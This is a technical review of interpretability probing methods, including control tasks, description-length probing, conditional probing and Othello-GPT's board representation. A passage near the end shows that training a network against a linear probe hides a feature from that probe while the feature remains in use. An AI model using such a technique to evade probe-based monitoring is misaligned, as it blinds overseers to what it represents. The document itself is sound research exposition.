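A probe's score on random labels can depend on the model as well as the probe, contrary to the assumption behind control tasks. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption in *Probing via Prompting* by running the same control task on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and on a copy with random weights. An MLP probe scored 69.6% on GPT-2 and 45.7% on the random copy, while a linear probe scored 48.8% and 35.8%.

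They ran into the problem while evaluating their own method, which puts trainable vectors in front of GPT-2's input and has the model itself output the tag, instead of attaching a probe. On the random copy, this prompting method did barely better than always guessing the most common tag, while the MLP probe reached 47.9%, so by that standard prompting learned the least by itself. Selectivity reversed the ranking, making prompting the worst of the three methods because it scored 74.5% on the random tags.

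The objection is fair, and the comparison of ELMo's layers already depended on it, since the control score there changed from layer to layer while the type of probe stayed the same. In a layer sweep, the selectivity curve combines how readable the target is with how readable word identity is, and both vary with depth. Plotting target and control accuracy separately is more informative.

The term "random weights" also needs a definition, because studies randomise different parts of the model. Random layers made memorising easier in ELMo and harder in GPT-2. A likely reason is that Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors beneath the random layers, whereas Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2.

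Pimentel and colleagues, who argued for always using the best probe, proposed a different control. Their control function keeps the real labels and randomises the representation. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, compared the two ideas. They start from Pimentel and colleagues' own bound, in which a probe's average loss exceeds H(T) − I(R; T) by D, its distance from the true probabilities. A low loss can therefore mean that the representation has a lot of information or that the probe fits well, so Zhu and Rudzicz defend the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues had rejected. Subtracting the real loss from the control loss gives

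control loss − real loss = I(R; T) − (D on the real task − D on the control task) + a constant

The control function gives an expression of the same form. Both methods therefore estimate the information well if the probe's error, D, is the same with and without randomisation. Nobody can check this directly, because D depends on the unknown true probabilities.

The derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the representation. They aren't independent in the original control tasks, because the label depends on the word and the representation identifies the word. If they were, no probe could score 92.8% on them. The derivation therefore establishes the equivalence only for an idealised control task.

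The experiments also provide only weak support for the paper's summary that the two criteria "highly agree". Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with more than 10,000 settings on multilingual BERT and ranked the settings by each criterion. The rank correlation between selectivity and the control-function score was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They point out that the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion correlate about as strongly with each other, but those correlations were also low, at most 0.18.

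### Scoring accuracy and effort together

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with a measure that also reflects how hard it is to learn to predict the labels from the activations. In this setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels. If both already had the same trained probe, the score would be the probe's total loss in bits. But the receiver doesn't have the probe, so the sender needs extra bits to communicate it. There are two ways to count these extra bits.

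The online code transmits the labels without sending the probe, because the sender and receiver start with the same untrained probe and training procedure. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, using log₂ K bits per label for K classes. Both sides train the probe on these labels, and the sender uses it to encode the next batch, which brings the share sent to 0.2%. They retrain and continue to 0.4%, 0.8% and so on until the receiver has all the labels. A probe that learns from few examples saves bits early, so the total code length is closely related to the area under the learning curve.

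The variational code sends the weights themselves, but only as precisely as necessary. Its length is

KL(β ‖ α) + the expected loss in bits

where α is a distribution over weights that both sides agreed on beforehand and β describes the trained weights with their uncertainty. A weight that can vary without harming the predictions is cheap to send. The version that Voita and Titov used also removes superfluous units from the probe during training.

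They applied both codes to ELMo and the part-of-speech tasks, using an MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Without any model the labels would cost roughly 5,100 kilobits. The online code gave these lengths:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Kilobits, real / random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First recurrent layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
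| Second recurrent layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, probes predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones in 8 of 10 settings. The code for the random tags was still much longer. Pruned probes were also larger for the random tags. In probes of the first recurrent layer, the two hidden layers shrank to 272 and 260 units for the random tags, compared with 55 and 35 for the real ones.

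Description length is also more stable than accuracy. The first recurrent layer had higher accuracy than the second with one random seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and lower accuracy with another (97.38% to 97.48%), while the layers' description lengths stayed clearly separated across five seeds. When accuracies in a sweep differ by only a fraction of a point, the ranking is therefore weak evidence about which layer is best.

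ELMo's first recurrent layer is the better one for parts of speech by description length, but the worse one by selectivity. The shorter code does not show why the probe learns more easily from that layer, and the reason could still be that the word is easier to identify there.

Measuring description length could make the MLP probe's curve more useful for locating a computation. An MLP probe in the calculator might reach the same accuracy at layers 4 and 8, but it would have to learn multiplication at layer 4 and only copy out a number at layer 8, so the description length should be shorter at layer 8. I expect this to work best for targets that take many examples to learn, since the difference would be small for something like a two-bit XOR.

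Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that had random weights above the trained word vectors. On part-of-speech tagging, a probe on the first recurrent layer reached 97.8% accuracy with the trained weights and 95.7% with the random ones, but the online code was about 50% longer with the random weights (294 kilobits versus 192). In the random network, code length was almost identical at both recurrent layers on all seven language tasks they tried.

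### Subtracting what the input layer explains

Researchers often subtract the score of a probe on the word vectors from the score of a probe on a deeper layer. Hewitt and colleagues describe a case where this difference is misleading. Suppose a layer represents part of speech only for words whose part of speech is ambiguous. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on that layer would score lower than a probe on the word vectors. The difference would be negative, even though the layer contains the part-of-speech information that the word vectors lack.

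Conditional probing, their alternative, gives the baseline to both probes. For a baseline B and a layer's activations x, it measures

score of a probe on [B, x] − score of a probe on [B, 0]

The square brackets join two vectors end to end, and the zeros keep the input the same size. The result measures only what the layer adds to B, and information that is present in B but missing from x does not lower it. If the score is the negative loss, the result estimates the usable information in x about the target, given B.

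With linear probes and ELMo's word vectors as the baseline, subtracting the baseline score gave the first recurrent layer 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information and the second 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer still scored higher, but much of its lead under subtraction came from information already in the word vectors.

RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, showed the same effect over more layers. Plain subtraction shows part-of-speech information decaying in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that the part the word vectors don't explain stays readable into deeper layers, so the decay is mostly a loss of word identity. Conditioning also reduced the differences between layers for grammatical relations, but didn't change the trends for named entities or sentiment. A linear probe's curve can therefore fall with depth while the information that the model added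 from context remains.

One could also use the previous layer as the baseline. With linear probes, the difference would measure what each layer makes newly readable at that position. This baseline would be better than the word vectors for finding where a computation happens, but Hewitt and colleagues did not try it.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares every probe score with two reference points. The floor is what simple features of the input already predict, without the model. The ceiling is the best that anyone could do with the full input, and the distance between them is the headroom. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

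U = (probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For classification, accuracy replaces R². In scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, a probe reached an R² of 0.81 on one dataset, but the cells' sequencing depth alone gave a floor of 0.60. On another dataset, the probe reached 0.57 with a floor of 0.13. The probes recovered 57% and 52% of the headroom, so the model did about equally well on both.

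Garg then calculated floors for several well-known results on language models. In one of these, Gurnee and Tegmark had trained linear probes on Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, to predict where a named place is or when a person lived. Garg calculated the floor for this result using only the spelling of the name, represented as counts of short letter sequences.

| Target | Floor (R²) | Probe, 7B / 70B model | Share of headroom |
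|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

The spelling of a place's name predicts a surprising amount about its location, but the probes for the world and the US score well above this floor. The probes for New York City do not, so neither model's score there is evidence of an internal map of the city. Names in New York City often contain a borough or a number, which makes location easier to predict from spelling, and the floor's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 0.37.

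The evidence for truth probes is stronger. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and tested whether the probes transfer to other topics. For statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, a baseline that uses only the wording reaches an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe's success on them reveals little. But when Garg trained this baseline on the number statements and tested it on translations from Spanish, its accuracy fell to 0.49, while the published probes reached 0.97. Other transfers were weaker. A probe trained only on "larger than" statements scored 0.07 on "smaller than" statements with the 13B model and 0.55 with the 70B model.

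Chen and colleagues reported probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier given only the words of the conversation reaches 0.92 to 0.98. Language models wrote these conversations while role-playing users with given attributes, and the text contains plenty of clues to those attributes. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracies don't show whether the chatbot has an internal model of the user.

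The normalised score exaggerates small differences when the floor is high. With a floor of 0.97, a difference of one point between probe and floor is a third of the headroom, so for the user attributes only the raw comparison makes sense. The ceiling is also often hard to know. It is exactly 1 for a board game, because the moves determine the board, but Garg also set it to 1 for places, truth and users, which can make a good probe look worse than it is. The floor is an estimate too, and a better method of predicting the quantity from the text could raise it.

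Knowing the ceiling can change the conclusion. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several noisy studies, a task for which the exact floor and ceiling can be calculated. Unfamiliar data contained less information about one of the quantities the model needs, so the ceiling for that quantity fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 and the gain from conditional probing roughly halved, but the share of the headroom rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82. Without the ceiling, the drops in R² and gain would have suggested that the representation had got worse.

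In a sweep over one dataset, the floor and ceiling are the same at every layer because they depend only on the inputs and labels, so normalising stretches the curve without moving its peak. But if a threshold defines the onset layer, it has to be above the floor. For world locations, spelling alone can give an R² above 0.5, so reaching a threshold of 0.5 at layer 3 would not show that the model has started to compute location there.

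### Projecting out a simple explanation

Another way to control for a simple explanation is to subtract what it predicts from the activations and probe the remainder. Steier (2026) did this in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, using models that predict molecular properties. The paper tested how much the activations reveal about the arrangement of a molecule's atoms, apart from which atoms it contains. Steier described each molecule's composition with six numbers: the shares of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine, and the number of atoms. A linear regression predicted the activations from these numbers, and Steier probed the residual, which is the activations minus the prediction.

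As a check, Steier had the probes predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, scored an R² of about −0.003, no better than always predicting the mean. Gradient-boosted trees, a strong nonlinear method, scored between 0.68 and 0.95 on the same residuals, depending on the model.

The projection removes only what is linear in the composition. Suppose a feature z takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and one activation contains its cube: 0, 1, 8 and 27. Subtracting the best-fit straight line leaves residuals of 4.2, −3.6, −5.4 and 4.8. These have zero correlation with z, so a linear probe can't use them to predict z. But each value of z has a different residual, so a nonlinear probe can still recover z.

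Steier calls the trees' scores inflated and recommends linear probes for residuals. The advice is sensible, but the trees' scores weren't wrong, because the residuals still contained information about composition. Ridge regression's score of zero is a result of the projection, not a discovery about the models. Average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the element shares, so the projection guarantees that a linear probe fails, apart from small differences between training and test data.

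The same problem should affect MLP probes. If a researcher projects word identity out of a layer and an MLP probe still predicts the part of speech, the probe may have recovered the word from what the projection left behind. The probe gap would then be large for a reason unrelated to the model's computation. Conditional probing with MLP probes avoids this because the baseline probe can also use word identity nonlinearly.

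Comparing inputs that don't differ in the simple feature at all is safer still. Steier did this with structural isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. A linear classifier had to decide which of two isomers has the larger gap between two of its electron energy levels. Classifiers that used only the composition part of the activations scored 52.5%, close to chance, while those that used the residuals scored between 66.5% and 94.6%, depending on the model.

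## Networks whose hidden state is known

Nobody knows in advance what a language model represents, so controls can only narrow down what a probe score means. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by training a network on data from a process they control, such as a board game or a simulated market. They then know the hidden state behind every input and can compare it with what each probe recovers. The best-studied network of this kind is Othello-GPT. At first, researchers could read its board state only with MLP probes, and they wrongly concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

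### A transformer trained on moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change squares on the far side of the board, and the same disc can flip several times in a game.

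In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. The model has eight layers with eight attention heads each, and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Its input is a list of moves, each given as one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The training data doesn't include the rules, the disc colours or the board. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain this, because a second model, trained without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

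The moves determine the board completely, so a short program can label every square after every move.

### The 2022 probes

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the residual stream at the latest move. Their linear probe was a classifier with three weight vectors per square, and their MLP probe had one hidden layer. These are the percentages of squares that each probe got wrong, in the trained model and in a copy with random weights:

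| After layer | Linear, random weights | Linear, trained | MLP, random weights | MLP, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

The linear probe's error never fell below 20%, while the MLP probe's fell to 1.7%. The standard deviation between training runs was at most 0.1 percentage points over 100 random seeds. On the random network, the MLP probe was hardly better than the linear one, so it couldn't reconstruct the board from just any mixture of the moves.

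The linear results are even weaker than they look. On average about 47% of the squares are empty, and emptiness is easy to decode because a square stays empty until someone plays there. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong about 27% of the time. That is close to the linear probe's error on the random network and only a few percentage points above its error on the trained one.

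Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board in a form that appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way". In the calculator example, however, a wide gap between the two probes meant that the network had not yet combined the factors. By that reasoning, every layer of Othello-GPT would contain the information needed to compute the board, but the model would never compute it.

They also trained a model on about 110,000 championship games by human players. The MLP probe's error on this model never fell below 9.4%, and 5.17% of the model's top predictions were illegal moves. The probe was less accurate on the model that was worse at predicting legal moves, which suggests that its accuracy reflected something about the model and not just the probe's own capacity to learn the task.

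### Mine and yours

*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (Nanda, 2023) describes neurons in the same model that fired on every second move. One of them responded to "D1 is white and E2 is black" on odd-numbered moves, when black is to play, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. Both conditions mean "D1 is the opponent's and E2 is mine", where "mine" refers to the player about to move. This labelling suits the task because swapping the colour of every disc turns black's legal moves into white's. A model that tracks relative colours therefore needs only one set of rules to predict moves for both players.

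Nanda then trained one linear probe on odd moves and another on even moves, still with the labels black and white. Each was almost perfect on its own half of the moves, and their weights were nearly exact negatives of each other. A single linear probe trained on all moves has to fit both halves with one set of weights, so the opposite weights cancel.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled every square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" and trained one linear probe on all the moves. The probe reached 99.6% accuracy.

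Absolute colour is an XOR of relative colour and whose turn it is:

| To move | Disc belongs to | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | player to move | black |
| Black | opponent | white |
| White | player to move | white |
| White | opponent | black |

For each square, let m be 1 if it holds a disc of the player to move, −1 if it holds an opponent's disc and 0 if it is empty. Let s be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then m × s is 1 for a black disc, −1 for a white one and 0 for an empty square. The activations contain m and s, but no weighted sum of them gives the product. Nanda suspects that the 2022 MLP probe read both features and multiplied them itself.

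The MLP probe performed the last step of the computation at every layer, as sceptics of MLP probes would expect. But the model didn't need that step, and it had already worked out the flips, which is the hard part. The linear probe failed because of how the researchers had labelled the squares. Some language models make XORs linearly readable for no obvious reason, but Othello-GPT doesn't here.

The outcome was not obvious beforehand. Nanda learned afterwards that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had predicted that the MLP probe was computing on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both papers, had expected a truly nonlinear one.

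Nanda and colleagues add that whether a code counts as linear can depend on how one describes the world. For example, a network that computes gravity might have a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron is a nonlinear code for distance but a linear code for squared distance, which is the quantity used in Newton's law.

### Lining up the layers

Li and colleagues number the layers from 1 to 8, where 1 is the residual stream after the first layer. Nanda and colleagues number them from 0 to 7 and define 0 as the token embedding, before any layer has run. Nanda and colleagues' results for the old labels fit this definition. At layer 0, their linear and MLP probes score 62.2% and 63.4%, about the same as guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game (61.8%). At layer 1, their MLP probe scores 88.6%, close to the 88.7% that Li and colleagues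 found after the first layer.

The results for mine, yours and empty don't fit. They start with 90.9% at 0, but the embedding encodes only the latest move, and nobody could infer nine tenths of the board from that. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer model and the same kind of probe, and found 90.8% after the first layer. Their next seven values also agree with those of Nanda and colleagues to within 0.1 points. The relabelled results in the Nanda paper therefore almost certainly start after the first layer. With that correction, the accuracies in percent line up like this:

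| After layer | Linear, black/white (Li) | MLP, black/white (Li) | Linear, mine/yours (Nanda) | Linear, mine/yours (Hazineh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1 | 88.7 | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 79.5 | 92.5 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 79.6 | 95.2 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 79.4 | 96.6 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 78.9 | 97.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| 6 | 78.4 | 98.2 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 77.8 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 76.9 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

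The linear probe with the new labels beats the MLP probe with the old ones at every layer. The new results also help explain the MLP probe's drop at layer 8. Relative colour stays as readable as before, so the model still represents the board. Predicting the old labels also requires information about whose turn it is, which may be harder to read just before the output.

One baseline in the Nanda paper looks wrong. Its linear probe on a network with random weights scores about 35%, but a probe could score 47% by always answering "empty". It is therefore better to use the figures from Li and colleagues, whose equivalent probe is right on more than 71% of squares.

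The corrected curve rises gradually, so the layer where Othello-GPT "computes the board" depends on the threshold. It is layer 3 with a threshold of 95% and layer 5 with a threshold of 99%. The gradual rise is what we would expect if each layer corrected some of the remaining errors. Nanda and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied the model's output layer to the residual stream at earlier depths. The top-ranked move was legal 78.5% of the time after layer 1, 95.1% after layer 5 and 99.9% after layer 8.

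Later work has also found that linear probes can read the relative board. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) trained another Othello model and also found that linear probe accuracy rises with depth. *MetaOthello* (2026) extends the result to models trained on two variants of the game at once, although probes are somewhat less accurate on those models and at earlier layers. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) starts from the same relative labels and looks for structure that a separate probe for each square would miss, since squares and colours are distinct concepts. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) takes its activations after layer 5 because probe accuracy is high there.

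A linear probe finds one direction for each distinction, but the model could hold a second copy of the board elsewhere. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested this by removing the probe's directions from the activations after layer 5 and training a new linear probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three equally common classes. This is good evidence against a second linear copy, but it doesn't rule out a nonlinear one, since removing a linear direction can leave nonlinear traces.

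### Where the parts of the board come from

Researchers have traced only one part of the board state, whether a square is empty, to a single block. Nanda and colleagues used the linear probe's direction for "empty" to tell empty squares from occupied ones, with 76.8% accuracy at the embedding and 98.9% after the first attention block, before the first MLP block had run. Attention brings in the earlier moves from their token positions, and every square played in those moves is occupied.

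They confirmed this from the weights. For each square, they computed what the first layer's attention heads add to the residual stream when they attend to a move there, and compared it with the probe's "empty" direction. The average cosine similarity was −0.86, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. So the heads add a signal that the square has been played, and the probe identifies empty squares by the absence of that signal. The linear probe, the weights and the rules of the game all indicate that this computation happens in the first block.

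Colour takes more layers to compute because discs can be flipped. Hazineh and colleagues found that practically all heads in layers 3 and 4 attend either only to moves by the player about to move or only to the opponent's. Their output can indicate which of the two placed each disc.

The model also represents which discs the latest move flipped. A linear probe for these flips reached an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 97%. A program would naturally use the flips to update the board after each move, but a transformer with eight layers can't do that for a game of 60 moves. Nanda and colleagues regard the flip feature as a clue to how the model computes the board state, but they haven't explained its role.

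### How much of the board needs no flips

The first layer's heads can already make available who placed each disc, so a useful baseline is the accuracy a probe can reach from that information alone. In an October 2026 reanalysis, Garg computed accuracy floors for Othello-GPT from summaries of the moves, without simulating any flips. Knowing only the square and the move number gives an accuracy of 0.62. Adding which of the last four moves, if any, was on the square raises it to 0.66. Adding who placed each disc, and how long ago, raises it to 0.80.

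In this reanalysis, the linear probe on black/white/empty labels scored 0.74, worse than a placement baseline that ignores flips. In conditional probing, adding the model's activations to this baseline lowered a linear probe's accuracy by 0.001. With the relative labels, the baseline scored 0.81 and the linear probe scored 0.99, and adding the activations to the baseline raised accuracy by 0.18. A linear probe can therefore read most of what the flips contribute to the board, but only with relative labels.

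Garg's MLP probe on the old labels scored 0.89, which is 45% of the headroom, while Li and colleagues' reached 98.3% accuracy in 2022. The gap is probably because Garg trained on far fewer positions, about 4,700 per square. With the same small training set, a linear probe on the relative labels reached 0.986. Relabelling removes the XOR, which the MLP probe needs a lot of data to learn. If an MLP probe needs much more data than a linear probe on a closely related target, the related target may be closer to what the model represents.

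### Changing the board inside the model

Even if a probe can read the board from the activations, that information might not affect the model's moves. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues edited the activations to change the state their MLP probe predicted for one square. They adjusted the activations at the latest move by gradient descent until the probe predicted the new state, ran the next layer, and repeated the edit there, up to the last layer. They had to repeat the edit because later layers tended to restore the original disc from unedited activations.

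If the altered board allows N legal moves, the model's N most probable moves should be exactly those. Li and colleagues counted the illegal moves among the model's top N and the legal moves missing from it. Without an edit, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors relative to the altered board. With edits from layer 4 onwards, the average fell to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model cannot have memorised moves for an impossible board, so this is strong evidence that it computes legal moves from something the edit changes.

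Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with vector addition. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the linear probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream at each layer.

| Edit | No edit | Gradient descent on MLP probe | Adding linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The simpler edit worked at least as well. An MLP probe had guided the 2022 edits, but a probe that multiplies relative colour by turn changes its answer when relative colour changes, so gradient descent could find the linear direction through it. The success of those edits had seemed to support a nonlinear representation. However, a successful edit shows only that the probe has found something the model uses, and the model may use it in a different form from the one the probe reports.

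Subtracting the "flipped" direction for a disc that the latest move had flipped also worked, though less well. It reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time. The edits changed the model's predictions mainly when made in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect, although the linear probe's accuracy is at or near its highest there. They think the model finishes computing the board in the middle layers and uses it there to choose its moves. The board then stays in the residual stream without further effect. The layer with the highest probe accuracy could therefore be one where the information no longer affects the model's predictions.

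Hazineh and colleagues also trained a one-layer model, which plays legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could decode the board from this model about as well as from the big model after layer 1, but editing the board representation didn't change the moves. They conclude that the small model doesn't use this representation. The test doesn't establish that, because no attention or MLP block comes after the edit. The edit could affect the moves only through the output layer, which can't combine several squares to check whether a move is legal.

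### Legal moves before the full board

If the model always worked out the board before the moves, the board should become readable at an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the linear probe got all 64 squares right with the earliest layer from which the output layer ranked every legal move above every illegal one. Up to about move 30, the results fit the expected order. After that, the legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board, increasingly so as the game went on.

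Requiring all 64 squares to be correct is a harsh test, because a probe with 99% accuracy per square would get the whole board right only about half the time if its errors were independent. But Nanda and colleagues found the same pattern when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that make the legal moves legal.

They suggest that the model has a shortcut for the late game. Few squares are empty by then, and an empty square is increasingly likely to be a legal move, so the model may need only rough information about the squares around it. Probe accuracy also falls late in the game. Either the model devotes less computation to the board because it has a shortcut, or it learned the shortcut because the board is hard to compute.

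However, editing the board after move 30 still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model still uses the board. A network can therefore use two routes to the output on the same input, and the order in which two quantities become readable doesn't show that the model computes the later one from the earlier one.

### A feature stored as distance from zero

A 2026 puzzle for people learning about AI safety contains a nonlinear code that, unlike Othello-GPT's, doesn't disappear with better labels. The puzzle uses a small five-layer network that receives a text as a vector of 384 numbers. The network decides whether the text contains each of eight things: a number, a question, a colour, food, sentiment, a country, a person or a body part. It is more than 95% accurate on all eight.

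The task is to find the one feature that the second hidden layer, with 64 activations, doesn't represent linearly. One solver trained a linear probe and an MLP probe on that layer for each feature and scored them by AUC. AUC is the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Both probes scored at least 0.995 for seven features, but for "country" the linear probe scored 0.487 and the MLP probe scored 0.987.

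One possible explanation, as in Othello, was that "country" was the XOR of two other features, which the MLP probe could have computed from them. To test this, the solver compared the country labels with the XOR, AND and OR of every pair of the other seven features. The best of these 63 combinations matched the labels only 51.2% of the time.

In a plot of the activations, texts that mention a country lay closer to the centre. They didn't form a single cluster, since assigning each text to the nearer class average was right only 49.5% of the time. The length of the activation vector was a better predictor, with an AUC of 0.79 once the solver counted short vectors as evidence for a country. Distance from the centre therefore helped identify these texts, but apparently more in some directions than in others.

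A quadratic probe can find such directions. It computes a score of the form

xᵀAx + w·x + b

where the matrix A holds a weight for every square and every product of two activations. To keep A small, the solver first reduced the 64 activations to the 8 directions of greatest variation. The 8 values, their squares and their products make 44 inputs, and an ordinary logistic regression on these reached an AUC of 0.973. This probe is nonlinear in the activations but linear in its own weights, so it is as easy to train as a linear probe, and its weights are much easier to interpret than an MLP's.

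The next step was to split A into its eigenvectors q₁, q₂ and so on, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on:

xᵀAx = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …

Each term squares the position of x along one direction and multiplies the square by a weight. The eigenvalue with the largest magnitude was −8.47, more than three times the size of the next. A text's score for "country" therefore drops sharply as its position along q₁ moves away from zero in either direction. Position along q₁ alone gave an AUC of 0.944.

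This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the linear probe's direction for "food", and less than 0.4 in size with the directions for the other features. When the solver squared each text's position on the food axis itself and used nothing else, the AUC for "country" was 0.976. The network uses one axis for two unrelated features, as these made-up positions illustrate:

| Text mentions | Position on food axis | Position squared |
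|---|---|---|
| neither | −3 | 9 |
| a country | −1 | 1 |
| a country and food | 1 | 1 |
| food | 3 | 9 |

The sign encodes food, and closeness to zero encodes country. A linear probe for country fails because no single cut-off on the axis separates the two middle rows from the outer ones. An MLP probe needs only two hidden units, because ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) equals the distance of z from zero. The two features occur independently in the data, where each of the four combinations has between 365 and 386 texts, so the encoding does not rely on a correlation between them.

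The same quadratic test should give a different result for absolute colour in Othello-GPT than for "country", where a single dominant eigenvalue indicates a distance along one axis. The product m × s can be written as a difference of two squares, as in the calculator example. If the directions for m and s are perpendicular and equally scaled, A therefore has one positive and one negative eigenvalue of the same size. This prediction comes from the algebra, and nobody seems to have tested it on Othello-GPT.

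The puzzle network also differs from Othello-GPT in its later layers. Each of its eight outputs is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, converted to a probability. "Country" must therefore be linearly readable at that layer, and a linear probe's curve would rise between the second hidden layer and the last. The network's later layers extract "country" nonlinearly from layer 2, as the MLP probe does.

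The puzzle's makers presumably arranged for this code, so it is little evidence of how often ordinary training produces one. The solver then showed one way to produce such a code deliberately. While training the network, the solver also trained a linear classifier to predict "country" from a two-dimensional part of it, and gave the network the reverse of the classifier's learning signal, which pushed the network to make the classifier fail. Afterward, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.519 and an MLP probe had an AUC of 0.974, while the network was still 94.9% accurate on "country". The texts that mention a country had split into two clumps, with the other texts between them. Training against a linear probe can evidently prevent it from detecting a feature without removing the feature from the network.

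### Hidden volatility in a simulated market

A board and a yes-or-no label are exact, but many hidden states are continuous and reach the network only through noise. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility*, simulated six assets whose volatility drifts up and down in cycles. An asset's return at time t is

rₜ = exp(hₜ/2) × εₜ

where hₜ is the logarithm of its variance and εₜ is random noise. The networks received 21 past returns and had to predict the square of the next one. They never saw h, but Huang and Wang knew its value at every step and trained a linear probe, a ridge regression, to predict the next h from each asset's activations.

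They compared a one-layer transformer with one attention head to a plain MLP network with three hidden layers. (This MLP is the network under study, not a probe.) With a cycle of 365 steps and the training objective best suited to the task, the two networks reached almost equally good final representations in quite different ways. The median R² over ten training runs was 0.91 for the transformer and 0.90 for the MLP network.

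In the transformer, R² jumped from about 0 to about 0.9 before any attention layer. The model first applies a learned linear map to an asset's returns, then divides the resulting vector by its length. The jump came at this division, which is the network's first nonlinear step. No linear probe could have succeeded earlier, because a return is equally likely to be positive or negative at any level of volatility, so a weighted sum of returns is uncorrelated with h.

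Dividing by length makes volatility readable, but the linear map has to add a constant vector for this to work, which Huang and Wang's printed formula omits. Without that constant, the division would remove the scale of the returns, which volatility depends on. The larger the returns are relative to the constant, the more they determine the direction of the result, so the direction encodes the scale.

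Where R² jumped depended on the data. With a cycle of 178 steps, it again jumped at the division. With cycles of 30 or 90 steps, the transformer's MLP block added a good deal more. With a cycle of 21 steps, the same length as the input, R² stayed near zero until the model added its position vectors, which identify the asset, and then jumped to almost 1. Huang and Wang included this case as a control in which the network can memorise the state from the periodicity. It produced the steepest and highest curve in the study, even though it requires the least inference from the returns.

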